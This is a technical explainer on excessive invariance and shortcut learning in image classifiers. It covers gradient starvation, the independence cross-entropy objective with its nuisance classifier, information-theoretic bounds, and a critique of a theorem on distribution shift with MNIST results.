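Suppose each training image of a digit also has one white pixel on its left edge, at a different position for each digit. A network can set each class's logit to c times the brightness of the pixel at that class's position. The correct class then has a logit of c and the other nine have logits of 0, so the correct class's probability is p = eᶜ/(eᶜ + 9). When c is 0, p is 10% and the loss is 3.32 bits. Raising c to 5 reduces the loss to 0.085 bits, and raising it to 10 reduces the loss to 0.0006 bits, although the network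 has learned nothing about the shapes of digits.

The gradient shrinks with the loss. For the correct class's logit, it is p − 1, which goes from −0.9 at the start to about −0.0004 when c is 10. Every weight update for that image depends on these gradients, including any that would help the network recognise shapes. The loss never reaches zero, but the network can reduce what remains by increasing c further. Jacobsen and colleagues built a dataset of this kind, called shiftMNIST, and networks trained on it with cross-entropy misread most digits once the pixel was removed.

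### What the ignored variables still contain

In a fully invertible RevNet, the image x and the complete output (z_s, z_n) determine each other, so they carry the same information about the label. We can count that information in two steps. Learning z_s reduces the uncertainty about the label from H(y) to H(y|z_s), and then learning z_n reduces it to H(y|z_s,z_n). The two reductions are I(y;z_s) and I(y;z_n|z_s), where the second is what z_n adds for someone who already knows z_s. Together they make up everything that the image reveals about the label:

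I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n|z_s).

Learning the variables in the opposite order gives the same total, divided differently:

I(y;x) = I(y;z_n) + I(y;z_s|z_n).

For digits that people can always read, the total is 3.32 bits. If training succeeds completely, the first sum is 3.32 + 0. The zero means only that z_n adds no information about the class beyond what the logits contain. By itself, z_n could still contain any amount of that information, so the second sum could be anything from 0 + 3.32 to 3.32 + 0.

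Jacobsen and colleagues tested this on ordinary MNIST. The logits of a network trained with cross-entropy misclassified 0.39% of test digits, and a separate classifier that received only z_n misclassified 0.34%. By Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a limit on the remaining uncertainty, z_n held at least 3.27 of the 3.32 bits. The second sum was therefore close to 3.32 + 0, and nearly all the class information in the logits was also in the variables that the network did not use to classify.

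By this identity, the classifier can be improved by raising I(y;z_s) directly or by lowering I(y;z_n). Ordinary training does the first, but this stops helping at 3.32 bits. Because the data fix the total, lowering I(y;z_n) raises I(y;z_s|z_n), the information that only the logits supply, by the same amount. The independence cross-entropy (iCE) loss lowers I(y;z_n) by penalising class information in z_n.

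In the example with the white pixel, such a penalty stops the network from leaving a readable digit shape in z_n, but it does not guarantee that the logits use the shape. The logits could still depend on the pixel alone if the network stored in z_n the difference between the digit drawn and the digit that the pixel marks. This difference is always zero in training, so it carries no information about the class. The network would remain invertible because adding the difference to the marked digit recovers the drawn one. Jacobsen and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption in their theoretical guarantee.

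### Which feature a network learns first

The argument so far explains why a network that relies on the pixel has little reason to learn the shape, but not why the network would start with the pixel. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) propose in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that networks prefer the simplest feature available. They count a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as the feature allows.

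Shah and colleagues joined pairs of pictures into single images. One class combined a handwritten "0" with a photograph of a car, and the other combined a "1" with a truck. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and their outputs stayed essentially the same when the photographs were randomly swapped between images. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

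Saturation also predicts this result, because the digit alone can bring the loss close to zero. A second experiment distinguishes between the two explanations. Shah and colleagues built a dataset with one simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy and several complex features that each allowed 100%. The errors left by the simple feature should have kept the loss high enough for a network to learn the others. But the networks still relied on the simple feature alone and reached about 95% accuracy on test data. Their training accuracy was between 98% and nearly 100%, which suggests that they lowered the loss by memorising most of the exceptions instead of learning a better feature.

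Shah and colleagues also prove that a small network prefers the simple feature when trained with hinge loss, which is exactly zero once an example is correct by a fixed margin. Hinge loss, like cross-entropy, can therefore allow a network to ignore useful features.

Simplicity is one of several properties that could make a feature easy to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) find that networks can rely more on a feature that is easy to extract than on one that predicts the label better. Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs, are biased towards texture. If so, changing an object's shape while keeping its texture will often leave the output unchanged.

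Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that account in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They suppressed one kind of cue at a time, rather than presenting images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. The convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, though newer architectures and training methods reduced this reliance. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. A general preference for texture therefore seems unlikely, but a network that relies on local shape could still be insensitive to a change in how an object's parts are arranged.

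The broader term "shortcut learning", which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues reviewed in 2020, means relying on any feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. A network that does this can be expected to fail when the feature no longer predicts the label, but the concept can't be used to predict which feature the network will rely on.

### Why the other features may never catch up

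Gradient starvation is one explanation for why a network that learns the simplest feature first often fails to learn the others later. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term and describes a network that learned to separate photographs of cats and dogs by their light intensity. The network did not learn the animals' features, although they were still in the photographs.

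*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first in the training data weakens the network's response to the second at the end of training. Formally, dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0, where s₁ is the strength of the first feature and z₂* is the final response to the second. The paper proves that this happens with cross-entropy in a simplified case with two classes, two slightly coupled features and a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its weights.

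In a two-dimensional example, Pezeshki and colleagues moved two curved groups of points slightly apart so that a straight line could separate them with a gap of 0.1. The network had used both coordinates before the change, but afterwards it ignored the vertical one. They name excessive invariance as one possible consequence. Their theory predicts that penalising large logits will help the network learn the weaker features.

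Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) offer a different explanation in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They argue that simplicity bias describes only early training, and that the assumptions behind gradient starvation fail in a simple linear task where a model still relies on a shortcut. In this task, one input always equals the label, which is either −1 or 1. Another input, the shortcut, is ten times as large and has the same sign as the label in 90% of examples. The remaining 298 inputs are noise.

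An example's margin is the classifier's output multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the answer is correct. On data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent with cross-entropy moves towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Reaching that margin takes a weight of 1 on the reliable input but only 0.1 on the shortcut. After training on 1,000 examples, the classifier got all of them right, but it got less than 40% right on a test set where the shortcut usually had the wrong sign. It had used the noise to fit the training examples that the shortcut got wrong.

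Both inputs are equally simple by Shah and colleagues' measure, so simplicity cannot explain the preference for the shortcut. Puli and colleagues predict that the classifier will stop using the shortcut if training favours equal margins on all examples. They prove this for their linear task when there are more training examples than inputs.

### Recent tests of these explanations

Gradient starvation is named for shrinking gradients, but Pezeshki and colleagues did not explicitly show gradients diminishing during training, as *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, measured gradients in a model that detects toxic comments. The gradient soon fell almost to zero on examples where a misleading correlation gave the right answer. On the other examples, it started high but eventually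 decayed too. When the researchers trained a different model to predict the whole text of a comment from its label, the gradient did not decay. These measurements support the saturation argument, although they concern text rather than images.

Saturation does not always prevent further learning. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five integers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest integer was odd or even. They varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in training, then tested the models on sequences where it was always wrong.

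When the shortcut worked for 90% of the training examples, 77% of runs with a two-layer model reached perfect test accuracy at some point. This fell to 43% when the shortcut worked for 70% of the examples, and to zero when it worked for half. A one-layer model showed the opposite pattern, with success rates of 0%, 7% and 33%. In the two-layer model at the 90% setting, the exceptions to the shortcut eventually produced a gradient about 17 times as large as the other examples did. Chou and Hoang suggest that the exceptions can drive learning of the true rule once the other examples stop contributing, if the model has enough capacity. Their evidence is correlational, but it suggests that saturation does the most harm when a shortcut has no exceptions or when the network can memorise them.

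Classifiers can still prefer shortcuts when trained with a loss other than cross-entropy, so cross-entropy may not be the main cause. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows this for linear classifiers trained with squared error on data that form clusters, with most of the data in clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, the optimal weight for a cluster's direction has size π/(v + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the average variance within clusters.

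If two clusters each contain 45% of the data, two each contain 5%, and v is 0.5, the larger clusters get weights of 0.47 and the smaller ones 0.09. If v is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, so the preference for larger clusters nearly disappears. These are the weights at the minimum of the loss, so the preference does not come from training slowing down too early. Lim and colleagues also show that penalising large outputs does not change the decision boundary under squared error. The proofs cover only linear networks, though small experiments with a two-layer network agreed with them.

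The architecture also affects which features a network uses. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) combines a handwritten digit and a photograph in each image, either of which reveals the label. Changing the activation function, the nonlinear step between layers, could steer the network towards either one. The paper concludes that simplicity bias is not an inevitable effect of gradient descent. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* describes evidence that training methods without gradients also favour simple solutions, possibly because these occupy far more of the space of possible weights, so gradient starvation cannot be the whole explanation.

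The amount of data also affects which feature a network uses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length is the number of bits needed to describe the model, plus a number of bits for each example that is larger when the model predicts its label poorly. If a shape-based model takes 5,000 more bits to describe than a colour-based one but saves half a bit per example, it gives the shorter total description once there are more than 10,000 examples.

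Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits. The dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated with the predicted sizes (coefficient 0.976). When a white pixel always reveals the class, the theory implies that more data of the same kind will never lead a network to use shape, because shape does not improve the prediction on any example. More data can also make a network less reliable. In another experiment, networks first relied on the digit's shape, but with enough data they switched to watermarks that predicted the training labels better and would fail in a new environment.

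### The case for discarding information

A classifier has to discard information, and some theories treat this as an ideal. Tishby and colleagues developed the information bottleneck, a method for finding a representation z that contains as much information as possible about the label y and as little as possible about the input x, for example by minimising I(z;x) − βI(z;y), where β sets the importance of predicting the label. For digits, the ideal representation would contain the 3.32 bits that identify the digit and nothing about slant or stroke width.

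By this standard, the logits can leave out most of the image without being at fault. But the bottleneck does not determine which evidence the classifier should use. In the white-pixel dataset, reading the class from the pixel gives the same result as reading it from the shape for every training image, so both representations score the same. A classifier could compress its output to the class alone and still compute that class from all the available evidence.

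Cross-entropy is also adequate when the test data resemble the training data. The MNIST network that left almost all the class information in its ignored variables still misclassified only 0.39% of test digits. Jacobsen and colleagues accept that ordinary training is sufficient in most cases, and Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that gradient starvation can prevent overfitting by stopping a network from learning weak features. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes simplicity bias as generally beneficial, though it can lead to shortcuts.

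The problem can also be attributed to the dataset. If the labels always agree with a white pixel, they do not determine whether the task is to find the pixel or to read the digit. If the task were to find the pixel, a network that read only the digit would be the excessively invariant one. Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a similar thought experiment, in which a network is trained on a chess book with red arrows marking the best moves. The network can learn to follow the arrows without learning chess. They see no harm in learning the arrows, but object that the network leaves the information about chess unused. Learning both would help if the arrows disappeared, though not necessarily if they pointed to bad moves.

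The dataset is a less convincing explanation when it contains exceptions to the shortcut. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, networks trained to recognise blond hair also rely on gender because few of the blond people are men. The training set still includes 1,387 blond men among about 162,000 images, and the hair itself determines the label. Yet with ordinary training, Pezeshki and colleagues' network was right for only 40% of blond men, the rarest group, compared with 95% on average.

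Ordinary MNIST contains no planted marker, and people can read almost all of its digits. Metameric sampling creates combinations of z_s and z_n that nobody could have added to the training set in advance, because what these variables represent depends on what the network learns.

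## How does the independence cross-entropy objective work?

To detect class information in z_n, the variables that the classifier ignores, Jacobsen and colleagues train a second network, the nuisance classifier, to predict the class from z_n alone. To remove this information, the independence cross-entropy loss adjusts the main network so that its logits predict the class well while the nuisance classifier predicts it badly.

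### The loss

Take one training image. Let p be the probability that the softmax of z_s gives to the correct class, and q the probability that the nuisance classifier gives to it. The loss for this image is

L_iCE = −log p + log q,

and training averages it over all images. The two networks adjust the average in opposite directions:

min over θ, max over φ, of L_iCE(θ, φ),

where θ stands for the weights of the main network and φ for those of the nuisance classifier.

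The term −log p is the ordinary cross-entropy on the logits and does not depend on φ. The term log q is the nuisance classifier's cross-entropy with the sign reversed. Adjusting φ to raise log q therefore trains the nuisance classifier in the usual way, while adjusting θ to lower it changes z_n so that the nuisance classifier fails.

Suppose that p and q are both 98% for an image of a "5". The two terms are then 0.029 and −0.029 bits. Ordinary training could lower the loss on this image by at most another 0.029 bits. With iCE, the loss falls by 3.29 bits if z_n no longer carries information about the digit and q drops to 10%, the probability of guessing correctly among ten classes.

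The gradient can be small even when the possible gain is large. The gradient of log q with respect to the correct class's logit in the nuisance classifier is 1 − q, which is 0.02 in this example. The main network thus gets a weak signal when z_n reveals the class most clearly, which is the same saturation that affects ordinary cross-entropy. *Deep Concept Removal* (2023), which uses a similar adversary to remove chosen concepts from a network's representation, lists vanishing and unstable gradients among the known difficulties of this kind of training.

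The objective also has a problem at the other extreme, because log q has no lower limit. The main network can reduce the loss by giving every "5" the kind of z_n that used to belong to a "3", which makes the nuisance classifier confidently wrong even though z_n still identifies the digit. If the nuisance classifier keeps training, it learns the new mapping from z_n to digits and q rises again. An optimal nuisance classifier does at least as well as one that ignores z_n and outputs the class frequencies, so the average of log q cannot stay below −3.32 bits for ten balanced classes.

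*Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2023) changes this part of the objective to avoid the instability that maximising an error can cause. The main network learns to make the nuisance classifier give every class the same probability, instead of making it as wrong as possible.

### One training step

The two adjustments can alternate, as they do in the scheme that *Deep Concept Removal* describes. A step of iCE training then goes as follows:

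1. Draw a batch of labelled images and run them through the main network to get z_s and z_n for each.
2. Keep θ fixed. Let the nuisance classifier predict the labels from z_n, and adjust φ to raise the average of log q. Repeat this on more batches if the nuisance classifier is lagging behind.
3. Keep φ fixed. Compute −log p + log q with the updated nuisance classifier and adjust θ to lower the average.

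In the last of these operations, the gradient of log q passes backwards through the nuisance classifier into z_n, and from there into the main network. This step does not change the nuisance classifier's weights, but they determine which changes to z_n would reduce q. The nuisance classifier is not needed after training, since the decision depends only on z_s.

### What the nuisance classifier measures

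iCE is meant to reduce the mutual information I(y;z_n). Calculating it requires the true probability of each label given z_n, which is unknown for images. In *The IM Algorithm* (2003), Barber and Agakov showed how to bound mutual information using an approximation in place of the true probabilities.

Write r(y|z_n) for the true probability of label y given z_n, and q(y|z_n) for the nuisance classifier's estimate. The average of log r − log q is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far an estimate is from the truth. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree. The average of −log q is therefore at least H(y|z_n), so the bound given earlier for the logits has a counterpart for z_n:

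I(y;z_n) ≥ H(y) + average of log q(y|z_n).

H(y) depends only on the data, so the right-hand side is the second term of the iCE loss plus a constant. The gap between the two sides is exactly the divergence. Training the nuisance classifier raises the right-hand side without changing I(y;z_n), which narrows the gap, and a perfect nuisance classifier reduces it to zero. If the gap is zero, lowering the bound by adjusting θ also lowers I(y;z_n).

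Barber and Agakov wanted to maximize the information sent through a noisy channel. Their algorithm alternates between improving the approximation and improving the encoder, and both steps raise the bound. Raising the bound is safe because the true information can never be less than the bound. In iCE, the main network lowers the bound, and a low lower bound is compatible with any amount of information. When the nuisance classifier's loss is 3.32 bits, the bound is zero, but z_n might contain no information about the digit or might identify it completely.

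### Why a weak nuisance classifier is misleading

Suppose a task has two equally common classes and one nuisance variable, which is 0 for every image of class A and either −1 or 1, equally often, for images of class B. A linear nuisance classifier can do no better than give both classes 50%, because any slope that helps at 1 does as much harm at −1. Its loss is 1 bit, so the bound is zero. The variable still determines the class, and a classifier that used its absolute value would always be right.

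The main network can lower the iCE loss by moving towards such an encoding, which widens the gap in the bound without removing any information. It could also multiply a revealing variable by a millionth. This doesn't change the mutual information, but the nuisance classifier would need enormous weights to use the variable.

A nuisance classifier can also miss information that its architecture is powerful enough to detect. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to classify the sentiment of texts while using an adversary to remove information about the writers' race. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, slightly below chance. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same data using the finished representation, reached 56.0%. The adversary had been learning from a representation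 that kept changing, whereas the new classifier learned from a fixed one.

By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of 56% on two balanced classes guarantees a leak of only about 0.01 bits of information, but this is again a lower bound, and a better classifier might find more. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that predict age. Classifiers trained afterwards could still recover the attributes that the adversary was meant to remove, though less accurately than without the adversary.

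These two cases differ from iCE because their main prediction uses the same representation that the adversary is applied to, so removing an attribute that correlates with the target can make the main task harder. In iCE, the main prediction uses z_s and the adversary is applied to z_n, so an accurate prediction doesn't require any class information to stay in z_n. An adversary that is too weak causes the same problem in iCE as in the other two cases.

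Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a tight bound, much as generative adversarial networks depend on a good discriminator. They recommend testing the network after training, either with metameric sampling or with a more powerful nuisance classifier. Metameric sampling requires someone to inspect the images. The classifier gives a numerical estimate instead, but it may underestimate how much class information remains in the nuisance variables.

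Minimising an upper bound on I(y;z_n) would be better, because the information could not exceed the bound. Such bounds exist, but they require more knowledge. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) reviews one that also goes back to Barber and Agakov and, unlike most of the lower bounds, requires a known conditional density. Here that would mean knowing the joint distribution of all 774 nuisance variables of an MNIST image within each class.

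*CLUB* (2020) proposes an upper bound on mutual information that compares conditional probabilities for matching and mismatched pairs, such as the z_n of an image with its own label and with the label of another image. If a network has to learn these probabilities, whether the estimate is still an upper bound depends on how well it learns them. In the example with the values −1, 0 and 1, a linear model gives 50% to every pair, so the estimated bound is zero although the true information is 1 bit. Switching to this bound would therefore still require a strong classifier.

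### The maximum-likelihood term

In practice Jacobsen and colleagues add a further term to the loss, both to stabilise training and to encourage z_s and z_n to separate. The main network also learns to lower

L_MLE = −Σₖ log pₖ(z_n,k) − log |det J|.

Here z_n,k is the k-th nuisance variable, and pₖ is a normal distribution whose mean and variance the model learns. J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all the outputs with respect to all the pixels. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the network scales a small volume around the image.

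Without the determinant, the network could score well by squeezing all the nuisance variables towards a single value, where a narrow bell curve has a very high density. Halving a variable and the width of its bell curve doubles the density but also halves the determinant, so the score stays the same. The determinant takes little compute in this architecture. A block that adds f(a) to b shifts values without stretching them, so its determinant is 1 whatever f is. Only layers that rescale the activations can have a different determinant.

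The term helps because its bell curves are the same for every class. If the ten digits formed ten separate clusters in z_n, a single bell curve per variable would fit them poorly. More generally, consider a model of the whole image that treats z_s and z_n as independent. Its average cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by

I(z_s;z_n) + the misfit of the model for z_s + the misfit of the model for z_n.

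Better likelihood therefore favours less dependence between z_s and z_n. If z_s determines the class, I(y;z_n) cannot exceed I(z_s;z_n), so making the two parts independent would also remove the class information from z_n. This argument does not involve the nuisance classifier. Jacobsen and colleagues specify bell curves only for z_n and leave z_s to the cross-entropy term, so their loss is not quite the full model in this argument, but it also favours less dependence.

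Jeong and colleagues try to make the two representations independent by using another adversary. A small discriminator learns to distinguish the representations' joint values from samples of independent normal variables, while the encoder learns to make those values indistinguishable from the samples. This again raises the question of whether the adversary is strong enough.

### Why the network has to be invertible

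An ordinary network could minimize the nuisance penalty by discarding information. If it set every number in z_n to zero, the nuisance classifier could only guess, and I(y;z_n) would be exactly zero. In a dataset like shiftMNIST, the logits could still depend only on the white pixel, and the network would have discarded the evidence about the digit's shape without using it to classify.

A fully invertible RevNet cannot discard anything, so each bit of class information that leaves z_n becomes a bit that only the logits supply.

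Jeong and colleagues relax this requirement by using an ordinary encoder and training a decoder to reconstruct the image from both representations, with squared error as the penalty. This permits more conventional architectures, but the reconstruction is only approximate. Squared error is also a poor measure of how much class information the reconstruction keeps. A single white pixel can reveal the class but adds little to the error over a whole image, so a network could lose some of the evidence with almost no increase in the penalty.

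### Theorem 6

Jacobsen and colleagues use the chain rule to prove a guarantee about data that change after training. Let D be the training distribution and A the distribution after what they call an adversarial distribution shift. In the white-pixel dataset, A might contain digits whose pixel no longer matches the shape. Subscripts show which distribution a quantity refers to. The theorem has three assumptions:

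- Training has removed all class information from the nuisance variables: I_D(y;z_n) = 0.
- The shift does not make the nuisance variables more informative about the class: I_A(y;z_n) ≤ I_D(y;z_n).
- After the shift, knowing z_n does not increase what z_s reveals about the class: I_A(y;z_s|z_n) ≤ I_A(y;z_s).

The conclusion is that the logits keep the maximum amount of class information:

I_A(y;z_s) = I_D(y;x).

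The assumption that the nuisance variables do not become more informative excludes some simple shifts. Suppose ink colour is unrelated to the digit in training, so the network may store it in z_n. If every "3" is red and every "5" is blue after the shift, z_n becomes informative about the digit and the theorem no longer applies. The shift may be harmless, since the logits can still contain the digit's shape, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

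The last assumption rules out synergy, where two variables together give more information about a third than the sum of what each gives alone. It still allows redundancy, so z_s and z_n may contain the same information.

The proof is short:

1. I_A(y;z_n) ≤ I_D(y;z_n) = 0. Mutual information is never negative, so I_A(y;z_n) = 0.
2. The network is invertible, so I_A(y;x) = I_A(y;z_s,z_n). By the chain rule, this equals I_A(y;z_n) + I_A(y;z_s|z_n), and the first of these is zero. Hence I_A(y;x) = I_A(y;z_s|z_n).
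3. By the assumption against synergy, I_A(y;z_s|z_n) ≤ I_A(y;z_s). Hence I_A(y;x) ≤ I_A(y;z_s).
4. The network computes z_s from x, so z_s cannot contain more class information than x does: I_A(y;z_s) ≤ I_A(y;x).
5. The last two inequalities together give I_A(y;z_s) = I_A(y;x).

Jacobsen and colleagues thank a reader for finding a mistake in the proof. The proof in the current version, the fourth, depends on the assumption of no synergy at line 3, and the theorem would be false without it.

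No real network will reach I_D(y;z_n) = 0 exactly, but an approximate version of the result still holds. If z_n retains at most ε bits of information about y after the shift, the same derivation gives I_A(y;z_s) ≥ I_A(y;x) − ε, so the logits lose at most ε bits. However, ε is hard to determine because the nuisance classifier gives only a lower bound on it.

### How much the theorem guarantees

The objections below are analysis of the theorem, not results from Jacobsen and colleagues. They concern what the proof shows, what the assumption against synergy already implies, and whether information in the logits leads to correct decisions.

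The proof ends with I_A(y;x), the class information in the images after the shift, but the stated conclusion refers to I_D(y;x), the information before it. The listed assumptions do not require the two to be equal. For example, if the shift erases the digit in half of the images, the images contain 1.66 bits about the label on average instead of 3.32, and no classifier could keep more than that. A change in the class frequencies can also reduce the information. If only "3" and "5" remain, equally often, the label carries just 1 bit.

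This gap is easy to fix by either replacing I_D(y;x) with I_A(y;x) in the conclusion or adding the missing assumption. Jeong and colleagues add the assumption, stating that the corrupted image must contain as much information about the label as the original.

The assumption against synergy is a more serious matter. The chain rule allows the total to be split in either order, and setting the two sums equal gives

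I_A(y;z_s|z_n) − I_A(y;z_s) = I_A(y;z_n|z_s) − I_A(y;z_n).

The left side is not positive by assumption, so the right side isn't either. I_A(y;z_n) is zero by line 1 of the proof, so I_A(y;z_n|z_s) ≤ 0 and therefore I_A(y;z_n|z_s) = 0. This means that z_n adds no information about the class once z_s is known, or equivalently that z_s has all the class information in the image. The assumption is therefore equivalent to the theorem's conclusion once the nuisance variables contain no class information by themselves.

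The smallest example of what it excludes uses two fair, independent bits, z_s and z_n, with the label after the shift given by y = z_s XOR z_n. XOR (exclusive or) is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1.

| z_s | z_n | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

For each value of z_n, the label is 0 in one row and 1 in the other, so I_A(y;z_n) = 0. By symmetry, I_A(y;z_s) = 0. The two bits together determine the label, so the image contains 1 bit about the class, but the logits contain none of it. This case violates only the assumption against synergy, because I_A(y;z_s|z_n) is 1 bit while I_A(y;z_s) is zero.

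A network with such useless logits can still have low cross-entropy in training, because the synergy can be absent from the training data. If z_n is always 0 in training, y equals z_s there, and the classifier is perfect. The XOR relation has an effect only once the shift makes z_n vary.

The same thing can happen with ten classes on the white-pixel dataset. Both parts of the iCE loss are optimal if the network keeps the marked digit in z_s and only its difference from the drawn digit in z_n. Suppose the difference is taken modulo 10, so that it wraps around after 9, and the shift places the pixel at random. Then neither the marked digit nor the difference alone is related to the drawn digit. The logits contain no information about a drawn "5", even though a person can still see it clearly.

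The maximum-likelihood term does not prevent this encoding either, because a bell curve can very easily fit a variable that is always zero. A stronger nuisance classifier would not help, because that variable carries no information during training.

Independence between the two parts does not exclude synergy. Jeong and colleagues' Lemma 1, a comparable result, assumes that the two representations determine the image, that the nuisance representation contains no class information, and that the two representations are independent. The XOR example meets all three conditions even when the shift changes nothing, yet its main representation contains no information about the label. The lemma therefore also needs an assumption that excludes synergy.

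Even with the assumption against synergy, the theorem's result still depends on training to remove class information from z_n. For example, a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy can encode the white pixel in z_s and leave the digit's shape in z_n. When the pixel becomes random, z_n contains all 3.32 bits of class information and z_s contains none. The assumption holds because there is no synergy, yet the logits have lost all class information. Metameric sampling found this failure in ordinary MNIST networks, and removing class information from z_n rules it out.

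Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees that z_s carries information about the label, not that the classifier is accurate. The softmax maps z_s to label probabilities using weights fixed by training on the old data. After the shift, its cross-entropy equals H_A(y|z_s) plus a divergence between the true label probabilities and the ones it outputs. The theorem bounds the entropy term, but the divergence can be arbitrarily large, for the same reason that the nuisance classifier's loss can be high when z_n is informative.

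Suppose the main network gives a logit of 10 to the digit that the white pixel marks, adds 0.01 to the logit of the drawn digit, and keeps information about both digits out of z_n. In training the two digits agree, and the classifier is nearly always certain and correct. After the shift makes the pixel random, the extra 0.01 still identifies the drawn digit. The logits therefore contain all 3.32 bits about the drawn digit, and the theorem's conclusion holds. But the marked digit still has the largest logit, so the classifier is wrong on nine out of ten images.

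A new readout trained on labelled examples from after the shift could recover the right answers from these logits. Without such examples, nothing in the iCE loss makes the softmax rely on the shape rather than the pixel, because both predict the label equally well in the training data.

The example also shows the difference between two levels of the 2018 definition. An attacker who keeps all ten logits fixed can no longer turn a "3" into a "5", because redrawing the digit would move the extra 0.01 to another logit. Metameric sampling would therefore reveal no problem. But an attacker who only has to preserve the decision can leave the pixel in place and draw a "5", and the classifier will still output "3" with almost the same confidence.

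## How well did independence cross-entropy work?

On ordinary MNIST, iCE made the nuisance variables, z_n, much less informative about the digit without reducing the classifier's accuracy. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, the fully invertible RevNet had a test error of 0.39% with cross-entropy and 0.38% with iCE, a difference of one digit in 10,000. A separate classifier that received only z_n got 0.34% of the test digits wrong when the RevNet had been trained with cross-entropy and 27.70% wrong when it had been trained with iCE.

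Guessing among ten digits would give an error of about 90%, so the classifier on z_n still did far better than chance.

### Class information left in the nuisance variables

Fano's inequality converts the 27.70% error into a minimum amount of remaining information. Let e be the error rate of any classifier that predicts one of ten digits from z_n. The uncertainty about the digit for someone who knows z_n is then at most

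H(y|z_n) ≤ h(e) + e · log₂ 9,

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The first term is the uncertainty about whether the classifier's guess is right. The second covers the cases where it is wrong and the digit could be any of the other nine. For e = 0.277:

- h(0.277) = 0.513 + 0.338 = 0.851 bits
- 0.277 × 3.170 = 0.878 bits
- H(y|z_n) ≤ 0.851 + 0.878 = 1.73 bits
- I(y;z_n) ≥ 3.32 − 1.73 = 1.59 bits

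After iCE training, z_n still contained at least 1.59 of the 3.32 bits that identify a digit, or nearly half. After cross-entropy training, it contained at least 3.27 bits. The information available only from the logits, I(y;z_s|z_n), was therefore at most 0.05 bits with cross-entropy and at most 1.73 bits with iCE.

This network therefore did not meet the premise of Theorem 6, that z_n contains no class information. If z_n retains 1.59 bits of class information after a shift in the data, the approximate version of the theorem guarantees only that the logits keep at least 1.73 bits. If they kept just 1.73 bits, any readout of the logits would misclassify at least about a quarter of the digits, again by Fano's inequality.

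On the training images, the classifier on z_n had an error of 40.21%, which means that z_n contained at least 1.08 bits of information about the class. Classifiers usually have a lower error on their training images than on test images, but this one had a higher error. The main network had learned to hide the class in z_n on those same training images, and a plausible explanation is that this worked less well on new digits. If so, anyone who checks a network trained with iCE should use test images, because on the training images z_n appears to contain less information about the class than it does on new ones.

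### What the metamers looked like

Jacobsen and colleagues also repeated metameric sampling on the network trained with iCE, moving z_n in steps from one digit's values towards another's. The image changed only in handwriting style, whereas with cross-entropy it had turned into the other digit.

This result seems to conflict with the finding that a classifier can read 72% of the digits from z_n. Some of the remaining information may concern style. A "1" usually contains less ink than an "8", so a variable that recorded the amount of ink would help a classifier guess the digit, but changing it would only make the strokes thicker or thinner. Alternatively, z_n may contain faint traces of the class that a trained classifier can amplify but that barely affect the reconstructed image. In either case, the attack would be harder than one would expect from the 1.59 bits.

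Readers judge the example interpolations by eye. Having people label the results for many random pairs would show how often the attack still works on a network trained with iCE.

### The two shiftMNIST tests

The interpolations concern images that an attacker constructs. With shiftMNIST, Jacobsen and colleagues tested whether iCE also helps when a feature that was reliable in training stops being reliable. In the first version, the test images lack the white pixel that marks the class in training. In the second version, each digit has its own background texture in training, and the test images have shuffled textures. These are the test errors:

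| Network | Training loss | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Fully invertible RevNet | cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Fully invertible RevNet | iCE | 34.73% | 59.99% |

The texture test is harder because the background points to a wrong digit in about nine out of ten images, whereas removing the pixel only takes away a clue. The ResNet's 87.83% error is close to the 90% expected from guessing.

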